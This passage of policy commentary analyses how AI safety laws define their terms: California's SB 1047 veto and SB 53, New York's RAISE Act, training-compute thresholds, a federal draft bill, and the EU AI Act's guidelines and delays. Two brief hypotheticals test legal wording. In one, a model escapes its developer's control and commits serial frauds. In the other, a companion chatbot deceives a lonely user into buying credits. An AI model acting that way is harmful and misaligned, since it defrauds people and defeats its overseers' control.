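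The February bill told the Frontier Model Division to issue more specific requirements. In an August letter, Anthropic (2024) called that approach "too rigid, given the nascent state of AI technology". The final bill dropped the division and left the Government Operations Agency to issue non-binding guidance. Companies wanted different things, but the industry as a whole was asking for both clear duties and the freedom to work out its own methods, and more of one generally means less of the other.

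A commentary published by LawAI found the bill's rules reasonable but also favoured strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its models cause however careful it was. Courts would then not have to decide what reasonable care means. But strict liability works poorly for the disasters the bill addressed, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

### Who changed their minds

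Anthropic, the most notable critic to change its position, asked for major changes in July but wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) lists its remaining concerns, including one about the new annual audits. Auditors would have to measure compliance with every requirement, including reasonable care, so they might define that phrase before any court did.

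Several members of Congress still opposed the bill after it was amended. In a letter to the speaker of the Assembly on 19 August, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), they credited the amendments with "additional flexibility and clarity" but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". CalChamber, Chamber of Progress and Andreessen Horowitz also stayed opposed. OpenAI opposed the amended bill too, mainly because it wanted Congress to set the rules, and CalChamber had made much the same argument in April. A clearer definition of "reasonable" would not have satisfied opponents who thought California should leave the subject to Congress.

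The bill also lost support in the Senate despite its clearer wording, passing by 32 to 1 in an earlier version and by 30 to 9 in the final one. This doesn't show that the rewriting was useless, because national lobbying had grown in the meantime. Some of the nine may have objected to the bill all along and only later paid attention to it.

### Newsom's veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) hardly mentioned unclear language. He objected to the bill's two exact figures. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He wanted any framework to adapt as the technology changed and to rest on evidence about what AI systems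 can do.

JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reports that Newsom found the bill "insufficiently broad". Both this description and the headline's fit, because a limit based on size can cover both too much and too little, as the trade coalition had pointed out in April. Newsom therefore agreed with part of the coalition's case, but not with its charge of vagueness.

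Newsom's complaint was close to the opposite of the vagueness charge. He thought the debate was about whether to use cost and computation or to evaluate a system's "actual risks regardless of these factors". A standard for evaluating actual risks would have been vaguer than 10^26 operations. The bill, he wrote, did not consider whether a system worked in "high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. A legislature that added those tests would have to define "high-risk", "critical" and "sensitive", and CalChamber could have raised the same questions about each term that it had raised about "best practices".

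The performance clause that the drafters had removed as unclear would have only partly addressed Newsom's objection. Because it compared models on general benchmarks, it would have covered a cheaper model that matched the largest ones in general ability, but not a small model that was good at virology and little else.

In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi criticised regulating uses instead of models, arguing that nobody could enforce such limits on the people using a powerful system. Wiener said the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to Legal Dive. Newsom had promised to keep working with the legislature, and a year later he signed a successor bill that also set its threshold at 10^26 operations.

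## Successor laws in California and New York, and definitions by training compute

Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, Scott Wiener's follow-up to SB 1047, on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing the earlier bill. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and a heavily amended version of it in March 2026. Both laws now cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and both mainly require developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks. The drafters removed much of the wording that opponents had called vague, but they also dropped the rule against releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

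### How SB 53 became narrower

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards it applies. The law contains no duty of reasonable care. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted in September that the bill sets no standards for these documents and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage the risks. Anthropic, which supported the bill, preferred this approach to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before.

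Trade groups still objected to the definitions. In July a coalition led by CalChamber called the bill's three main terms "vague and contradictory" and complained that they largely overlapped, according to the committee's July analysis (2025). The terms were "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "dangerous capability". The table compares earlier wording with the enacted text, taken from *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an archive of AI laws.

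| Earlier in 2025 | As enacted | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous capability" defined separately from "catastrophic risk" | One definition of "catastrophic risk" | Clearer |
| More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or the same damage | Broader and equally clear |
| Harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | Harm from a "single incident" | Narrower, but less clear for linked crimes |
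| The model can "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" | The model carries out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Much narrower, with a new vague word |
| Developers report any unauthorized access to a model's weights | They report it only if it results in death or injury | Narrower and clearer |
| Main duties begin at $100 million in yearly revenue | They begin at $500 million | Narrower |
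| The framework gives "specific detail" | The framework "describes how" the developer approaches each subject | Vaguer |
| The attorney general can update who is covered | A state department recommends updates each year | Harder to change |

The coalition's objection to the overlapping terms was reasonable, and merging two of them helped. Its objection to "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" was weaker. It called the phrase contradictory, but the phrase only lists alternatives, and the coalition's main worry was that the list greatly widened the law. Shortening the phrase to "single incident" created a new borderline case. Suppose a model that has escaped its developer's control commits 2,000 related frauds in a month and steals $600,000 each time. The frauds total $1.2 billion and are plainly one scheme, but it is unclear whether they are one incident.

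The change to the cyberattack clause matters more. The earlier wording covered a gang that used a model to write ransomware and shut down a hospital network. The final wording seems to exclude such an attack if the gang supervised it, however much damage it did. A reader also has to decide how much supervision is "meaningful", a question diplomats in Geneva have not settled for weapons.

One of the better fixes was a late amendment specifying that a fall in share value does not count as property damage. A model's failure might wipe a billion dollars off a company's share price without hurting anyone, so the question was foreseeable. The amendment settled it in a sentence without weakening the law's protection against physical harm.

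### Exact definitions, general disclosures

The coalition wanted the bill to define risks more tightly but let companies describe their precautions more loosely. The July bill required developers to describe their tests and safeguards "in specific detail". The coalition asked for "a level of generality" instead, and compared detailed disclosure to a bank posting a plan of its security cameras online. It also argued that a company should be free to replace a safeguard with a better one. These are fair concerns, but the bill already allowed companies to redact anything that would endanger their security, and an outsider can't check whether a company has kept a promise that is too general.

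The committee had proposed a remedy for this in July. From 2030, independent auditors would have checked each year whether a company had followed its safety protocol and whether the protocol was "sufficiently clear" to support meaningful conclusions about its practices. By September the drafters had dropped the audits. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, which gives it a reason to keep its promises vague, and the law does not require an independent auditor to check for vagueness.

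The drafters also changed who can update the definitions. The July draft would have let the attorney general rewrite the definition of a large developer by regulation. Under the final law, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year from 2027 but can only advise the legislature. It has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria are close to Schuett's requirements for a legal definition. Leaving changes to the legislature gives companies more certainty, but a definition could be out of date for years if legislators ignore the advice.

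### The remaining complaints

In September the CalChamber coalition acknowledged "meaningful improvements" to SB 53 but still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. The coalition's clearest remaining complaint about vagueness concerned whistleblowers. The bill protects certain employees who report that their company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The coalition called these terms "inherently subjective" and wanted a bright line, because researchers may honestly disagree about what is risky.

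The same letter undermined this argument by claiming that existing law already protected whistleblowers well enough, citing federal laws that protect people who report "substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety". If employers can comply with that phrase in federal law, they can probably comply with it in SB 53. An employee also has to judge the danger before anyone has investigated it, so a bright-line rule might leave her unprotected if a reasonable report turned out to be mistaken.

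Chamber of Progress, the technology group that had campaigned against SB 1047, called the definition of catastrophic risk "vague and overreaching" in July. It objected to the words "materially likely" and to a threshold of $100 million in computing costs. Neither appears in the committee's summary of the bill, although the committee was adding a $100 million revenue threshold. The group suggested defining covered models by their capabilities, context and uses, which a developer would find harder to apply than a number.

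The coalition's other main objection was that the law depends on a developer's size. The governor's expert working group had also warned against this, because a small company can build a powerful model. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells almost nothing could train a model using far more than 10^26 operations and have to produce only a short report with details such as the model's release date and supported languages.

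### New York's rewritten law

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill that barred a large developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". When Governor Hochul signed it, she wrote that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She had already agreed with legislators to change it.

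The replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the whole article and copies most of California's definitions word for word. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* gives the original thresholds, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the new revenue test and penalties.

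| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, or distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | More than 10^26 operations, including later training |
| Developers with the main duties | Those that have spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models | Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue |
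| Harm | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion, in a single incident |
| Releasing a model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No general prohibition |
| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

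"Unreasonable risk" was the vaguest part of the original and the hardest to apply before a release. Under Hochul's agreement, legislators deleted the prohibition rather than making it more specific. They could have had the state's Department of Financial Services spell out which risks are unreasonable, since the amended law gives it broad power to write rules. This is the approach Hart had in mind for "safe systems of work". The deletion suggests that the prohibition's strictness was at least as much of a problem as its wording. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry.

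Copying California's definitions made New York's law easier to follow, because a developer can use one set in both states. New York also kept some stricter wording, such as the requirement that a company's framework describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. California lets a developer choose another "reasonable schedule" for reporting on the risks of models it uses internally, but in New York the state office has to agree to the schedule.

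The agreement also addressed the trade groups' complaint in California that a developer may know little about a model after someone else has modified it. Hochul's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), says that a developer reporting an incident with such a model may describe the limits of its knowledge. The developer must still report the incident.

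### Where the number came from

The figure of 10^26 appeared two years before either law in an influential paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). The paper proposed safety standards for "frontier AI models", defined as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. (A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.) The 24 authors included researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They admitted that their definition was "lacking in sufficient precision to be used for regulatory purposes", and they were not fully satisfied with any of the alternatives they considered.

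Their difficulty was that a regulator would need to know which models to supervise before anyone had trained them, and nobody could reliably predict which ones would be dangerous. Some of the authors preferred to define frontier development as work that goes beyond existing capabilities, for example by using more training compute than any model already in use. A regulator could apply that test without first assessing the danger. The paper also suggested a fixed threshold, "for example" 10^26 operations, because it was simple and objective, and because companies that could afford that much computing could probably afford to comply. President Biden's executive order on AI used the same number that October, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

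Anderljung and colleagues also warned that "broad" data and a "wide range" of tasks might be too vague for a legal definition. California and New York adopted both terms. In each state, a frontier model must be a foundation model, defined as one trained on a "broad data set", designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". A huge model that produces only video or only protein predictions would be a borderline case. This has probably mattered little so far, because the largest training runs have mostly produced general-purpose models, but a specialised biology model could be the kind of system that the laws' supporters worry about.

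### How to count to 10^26

A language model contains parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and learns from text divided into tokens. When the model processes a token, it uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more. This gives a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

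A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the 10^26 threshold. Training it further with 5% more compute brings the total to 1.008 × 10^26, just over the threshold. Both states count this later training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces its successful attempts.

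Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the result is about 3.3 × 10^24. Counting all the parameters would make it 18 times too high.

Even an exact number has borderline cases. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model has it write 6 trillion tokens of practice answers, then trains it on a few of the best. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the practice answers alone take 4.8 × 10^24 operations, which is the extra 5%. The laws count computing "for" reinforcement learning, which probably includes writing the practice answers. It is less clear whether they count computing that one model uses to write training data for another.

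The law is also unclear when a start-up downloads a model that another company trained with 9.6 × 10^25 operations and trains it further with another 5%. The definition of a frontier model includes the original training, so the result qualifies. But a frontier developer must have trained a frontier model and must be a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold, and the start-up used only a twentieth of that. A court could reasonably decide either way. These uncertainties affect only developers near the threshold, who can avoid them by staying well below it or by publishing the short report anyway.

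### Dangerous models below the line

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who contributed to the 2023 paper, became one of the best-known critics of such thresholds. In her 2024 paper *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, she argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that much smaller models soon outperformed, including the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. By the formula above, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train and the small Llama about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as many. Llama's developers trained it on much more text for its size.

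The two models show that one year's progress can outweigh a fivefold difference in compute. Both were far below 10^26, so they aren't evidence that a dangerous model has escaped either law. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold improvement per year. At that rate, a developer in January 2027, when New York's law takes effect, could match a 10^26 model from September 2025 with about a quarter of the operations. The fixed threshold would not cover the newer model, even though it was just as capable.

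Distillation is a more direct way to stay below the compute threshold. A developer trains a small "student" model on answers from a large "teacher", and the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities for a fraction of the compute. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned several existing models on about 800,000 examples produced with its R1 model. DeepSeek reported that one with 32 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests of mathematics and programming.

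A model can also improve after training if its users let it compute for longer before it answers. In a December 2024 test on a set of visual puzzles, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% with a modest amount of computing and 87.5% with 172 times as much. Neither law counts this computing, because it happens after training.

### Repairs to the threshold

Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos examined several of these techniques in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). California closes one loophole by counting later training toward its threshold, so a company can't avoid the law by stopping at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, calling the model finished and doing the rest as "fine-tuning".

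New York's original bill also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The amended law omits this clause, so a student model trained from scratch seems to count only for its own compute. The omission makes the law shorter but easier to evade. The clause was a precise answer to a known problem, although it had a weakness, since distillation can cost much less than $5 million.

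Anderljung and colleagues had suggested lowering the threshold by a formula as training becomes more efficient. If it fell by a factor of three each year, a threshold of 10^26 would drop to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. Developers would still have an exact number to follow, which the performance clause in the first version of SB 1047 did not give them. But the law would cover more and more models, including many that tests had already shown to be harmless. They also proposed minimal requirements for models trained with as little as a hundredth of the threshold if their developers publish the weights, because others could train those models further.

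Another option is to set the threshold relative to the largest model so far. The Centre for the Governance of AI forecasts 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run, a much more stable number than a fixed threshold would capture. This keeps the regulator's work manageable, but a model that needed supervision one year could be exempt the next merely because somebody had built a bigger one.

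For a fixed threshold of 10^26, the same forecast gives between 45 and 148 models by the end of 2028. In mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated that only a handful of models exceeded it, including xAI's Grok 4 at around 5 × 10^26. The number has presumably grown a lot since, but outsiders can only estimate it because the leading companies rarely publish their training compute. Neither state's list of required disclosures includes training compute, although a developer's report must list the languages the model supports. A citizen reading the report may therefore not know whether the model exceeds the threshold, though the developer does.

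### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds generally accept that compute is a poor measure of danger. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in a 2024 paper that regulators should use it as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and should not choose safeguards based on compute alone. California's working group agreed that thresholds "may function best when used as an initial filter", if a government uses them at all.

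The best argument for the filter is that new dangers will probably appear first in the largest models. If so, regulators and the public would learn about a dangerous ability from a company that had to report it, perhaps a year before smaller developers could reproduce it. That would give them some time to prepare, though the law would still not cover the smaller models. California's legislature acknowledged in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies may later pose significant catastrophic risk and require new legislation.

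A compute threshold can be crude if the consequences of crossing it are mild. Under SB 53, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork, so including such a model by mistake does little harm. But a crude first test should lead to a better second one, and the two laws are weak here because they leave each company to define its own capability thresholds, with words such as "significantly" and "meaningful", and to judge whether a model has crossed them.

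### A federal draft with the same numbers

Congress could replace both state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In October Politico published a second draft, which Anthropic had been circulating privately among congressional offices.

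Anthropic's draft bill borrowed California's figures for a different purpose, to limit when the government could block a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test companies' models and have 72 hours after an assessment to report an imminent risk.

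Those numbers help define the risks a company must write about under SB 53, but in the draft they would limit when the government could act. The word "imminent" would probably matter more there than either number. Suppose tests show that a model could guide an amateur through most of the steps to making a biological weapon, but nobody knows of anyone trying to make one. The weapon could kill far more than 50 people, yet a court might well decide that the harm is not imminent. The government would have to prove its case, so uncertainty would favour releasing the model. Anthropic took the opposite approach with Claude Opus 4, applying stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous.

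Safety advocates attacked the draft for this reason. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's bill, the FRONTIER Act, and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. The advocates also objected to its override of state laws. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic conceded this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

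Vague wording can do a lot of damage in a clause that overrides state laws. If Congress overrode state laws "on the safety of frontier models", for example, the clause would clearly cover SB 53. It might or might not cover a state law on chatbots for children, and companies could use that doubt to challenge the law in court. Congress could avoid most of this doubt by naming the laws it meant to replace, or by overriding only those that require the same reports as the federal law.

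Greater precision would not have satisfied every critic. Advocates who wanted to keep the state laws would still oppose an override that stated exactly which ones would disappear. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft translated the company's published proposals into legislative language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that Cimino had addressed some marginal concerns but not the central problem with the bill. In December Amodei said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

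## The EU AI Act

The European Union has had an AI law since August 2024, while Congress is still debating a first national one. The AI Act bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems such as software that ranks job applicants, and has separate rules for general-purpose models like those behind chatbots. Many of its key terms are broad, and the drafters left much of the detail to later guidelines from the European Commission (the EU's executive), a code of practice that outside experts would write for model developers, and technical standards from standards bodies. Some of this detail came late. Companies cited the gap when they asked for a delay, which they partly got in July 2026.

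### What legal certainty requires

In Europe, critics who call AI rules vague usually appeal to legal certainty, a general principle of EU law. It requires rules to be clear and precise, with effects that people can foresee, especially when a breach is expensive. A company that uses a practice banned by the AI Act can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher.

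The principle is less demanding than it sounds. In 2005 the EU's Court of Justice heard a complaint from members of a pipe-making cartel that they could not have foreseen how the Commission would calculate their fines. The court held that a law can be foreseeable even if people need legal advice to understand it, particularly if they are professionals used to being careful. It would probably apply the same reasoning to a large AI developer with its own lawyers.

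Legal certainty also matters to the people a law protects. If a welfare office uses software to decide who gets a benefit, an applicant has as much reason as the office to want to know whether the Act covers the software.

### Whether old statistics count as AI

Under the Act's definition, an AI system runs on a machine, has some degree of autonomy and "may" adapt once it is in use. It also "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", for example predictions or decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide this definition into seven elements, most of which exclude very little. All software runs on a machine, the word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, and a program has enough autonomy if it produces an output that nobody specified exactly. Whether a program counts as an AI system therefore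 depends almost entirely on whether it "infers" how to generate its outputs.

The Commission's original 2021 proposal was clearer. It covered software built with any technique on a list, which included machine learning and "statistical approaches". Critics objected that this would cover almost all software, so legislators dropped the list and adopted a narrower but vaguer definition.

Logistic regression is an old statistical method that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from several facts. A welfare office could use it to score how likely an application is to be fraudulent. The method was clearly on the 2021 list. Under the final text, one could argue that it infers, since it learns from past cases how much weight to give each fact. But the guidelines name it, in a passage about mathematical optimisation, among the methods that fall outside the definition because they do not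 go beyond "basic data processing". According to the guidelines, one sign of this could be that a system "has been used in consolidated manner for many years".

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) criticized that passage in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, published in February 2025 when the draft came out. It called the reasoning bizarre, because the age of a method has nothing to do with whether it infers. It also argued that the exclusion covers regression only when a program uses it to speed up another calculation, so a regression that decides who gets a benefit is still an AI system. This reading fits the purpose of the law better, but a welfare office could easily read the guidelines as excluding such a regression. The Commission left the disputed sentences in the version it adopted that July.

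Other examples in the guidelines are hard to reconcile with one another. The guidelines count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, but a few pages later refer to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". They also list search methods among the techniques of AI but exclude a traditional chess program, which works by searching through possible moves. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) says the examples seem to "lack an obvious underlying logic".

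Vagueness about what counts as AI may not matter much. *EU – Guidance On “AI systems”*, written by Linklaters lawyers and published by Conventus Law, describes the Act as "inch wide; mile deep", because its main duties apply to a few narrow categories where the sophisticated technology used will often clearly be AI. The European Commission agrees that the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the Act. This argument is mostly convincing, but welfare offices are an exception. Deciding who gets public benefits is one of the Act's high-risk uses, and an office may need only a simple, old method to do it.

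### How much harm is "significant"

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". According to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, the ban applies only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour in a way that makes "significant harm" reasonably likely.

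Suppose a companion chatbot learns that a lonely user buys more credits if it pretends to be hurt whenever he logs off. This deception costs him €30 a month. Few people would call that significant harm, but most would if it cost him €30,000. Some amounts in between are borderline, and which ones are depends partly on how much money he has.

The 2021 proposal mentioned only "physical or psychological harm", so it might not have covered his losses. The Commission's guidelines on banned practices also count financial and economic harm, according to EPR, a European network of disability service providers. The guidelines treat dark patterns (designs that trick users into choices they didn't mean to make) as an example of manipulation when significant harm is likely. They also require a plausible causal link between the technique and the distorted behaviour, as Privacy World's *The European Commission's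 Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains.

All this clarifies what kinds of harm count but not how much harm is required. A fixed monetary threshold would be clearer, but a company could then take slightly less than that from each of a million users.

No regulator had tested the wording by early 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that a year after the bans took effect, nobody had announced any enforcement, and that responsibility for it was divided among many national authorities. This doesn't support fears of arbitrary fines, but it gives the chatbot's user little reassurance.

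### A number that companies can dispute

The Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, these are models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". It presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

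The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the legal standard and the compute threshold work together. A developer should estimate its compute before the main training run, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. It may then argue that the model is not among the most advanced, using evidence such as actual or forecast test scores. The developer has the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Safeguards don't exempt it, because the Commission regards them as managing the risk rather than proving there is none. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

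This is a better design than a number alone. Developers can calculate in advance whether a model will cross the threshold, and they can contest the classification of a harmless model that does, which California's SB 53 doesn't allow. But the standard behind the number is still vague. A start-up that trains a model in 2027 with 2 × 10^25 operations and matches the best models of 2025 could reasonably argue that its model is no longer among "the most advanced", but the Act doesn't say whether that means the best three or the best thirty. The Commission says the required level will rise as capabilities improve. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, this leaves the Commission "broad interpretative leeway".

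The threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it, so over time it covers more models that are not among the most advanced. The Centre for the Governance of AI expects 100 or more models to be above the threshold by the end of 2028, and they can hardly all be among the most advanced. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, it may have to deal with many arguments about whether particular models above it are among the most advanced.

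Developers just below the threshold also face some uncertainty. A developer that matches the best models with 8 × 10^24 operations doesn't trigger the presumption, but the full duties may still apply because Article 51 classifies models by their capabilities. This approach makes the threshold harder to evade.

### What the guidelines settled

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, said the 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models were "providing legal certainty", according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. The guidelines added two figures to the one already in the Act.

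| Question | Figure | When the figure is not decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a general-purpose model? | More than 10^23 operations, and it can generate language, or images or video from text | The model can do only a narrow set of tasks, or is unusually general for its size |
| Does it have systemic risk? | More than 10^25 operations | The developer rebuts the presumption, or the Commission designates a smaller model |
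| Does a company that modifies someone else's model become its provider? | The modification takes more than a third of the original training compute | The figure is only an indication of a "significant change" |

The Act describes a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can do "a wide range of distinct tasks". The Commission admitted that this gave developers no specific test to apply, so it set a figure of 10^23 operations. Its consultation draft had proposed 10^22, but it raised the figure after deciding that the examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profits, which it did not think the Act should cover.

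The guidelines then give borderline examples. A model trained with 10^24 operations that only transcribes speech passes the numerical test, but it isn't a general-purpose model because it does only one thing. Models that only play chess or only predict the weather are also excluded. The guidelines discuss a sound-effects generator that can speak but can't keep track of a short conversation. Such examples are probably more useful to a developer than another definition.

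The guidelines also address the ambiguity of "release". A developer places a model on the market if it offers the model for download or lets customers use it over the internet, and in some cases if it uses the model only internally, for example to provide a service to others.

Under the one-third rule, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it uses more than a third of the operations the original took. If the original took 3 × 10^25, for example, the threshold is 10^25. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the final guidelines with the draft, the final version clarifies that the rule doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later versions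 count as the same model. A company that exceeds the threshold generally has to document only its own changes, but it also takes on the systemic-risk duties if they applied to the original model.

The Commission concedes that few modifications are anywhere near that large, so most companies can ignore the rule. But compute is the wrong measure in at least one important case. Removing the safeguards from an open model, which Brookings had described as very cheap, takes a tiny fraction of the original compute but may greatly change the model's systemic risk. The Commission could still treat whoever removed them as the provider, because the figure is only indicative, but someone who had relied on the figure would have good reason to complain.

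The European Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that the Commission will base its own enforcement on the guidelines. For a company deciding what to do next month, the Commission's published interpretation is therefore nearly as useful as a ruling, though a court could later overturn it.

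### Meta and the code of practice

The code of practice came out in July 2025. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and others must show compliance by "alternative adequate means". The code sets out a process for systemic risks in some detail, but it asks each company to define its own risk tiers and justify which risks it considers acceptable, much as companies do in their voluntary policies.

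OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta would not sign it. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code introduced "a number of legal uncertainties" and some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

These are different complaints, and the second explains Meta's decision better. Refusing to sign doesn't give a company more certainty, because it then has to persuade the Commission that some other method is adequate. Refusing makes more sense for a company that understands the code and thinks it asks too much. Meta may have had specific clauses in mind, but Kaplan's short statement didn't identify them.

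The Act exempts open-source models from some duties, and the guidelines, published the same day, settled one question about which models qualify. Meta had long described its Llama models as open source, but their licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Under the guidelines, a licence with that kind of limit does not qualify for the exemption.

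### The request to stop the clock

On 3 July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, published a letter asking the Commission to pause the Act for two years. They complained of unclear and overlapping rules. A Commission spokesman said the next day that there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed one for high-risk systems, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus.

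Companies had good reason to worry about the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Act requires such a system to have an "appropriate level of accuracy", but a firm whose software ranks job applicants can't tell from that phrase which errors to measure or how many are too many. A technical standard would specify how to test the software, and if the EU had formally recognised the standard, a firm that followed it would be presumed to have met the requirement. The standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline for finishing the standards. The Commission then missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk.

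In its proposal, the European Commission said that missing standards and guidance, along with delays in appointing national authorities and the bodies that assess products, threatened to raise companies' costs significantly. The duties were about to apply before the detailed rules existed, which reversed the order in Hart's arrangement for workplace safety.

### What the Omnibus changed

The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

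| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and welfare | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| New ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

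The regulation's preamble gives much the same reasons as the proposal: standards and national authorities were late, which had made compliance a heavier burden than expected. The preamble doesn't cite the Act's main definitions as a problem, and the regulation left the definition of an AI system unchanged. The companies had also asked in their letter for a pause in the duties for general-purpose models, but the regulation didn't postpone these, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026.

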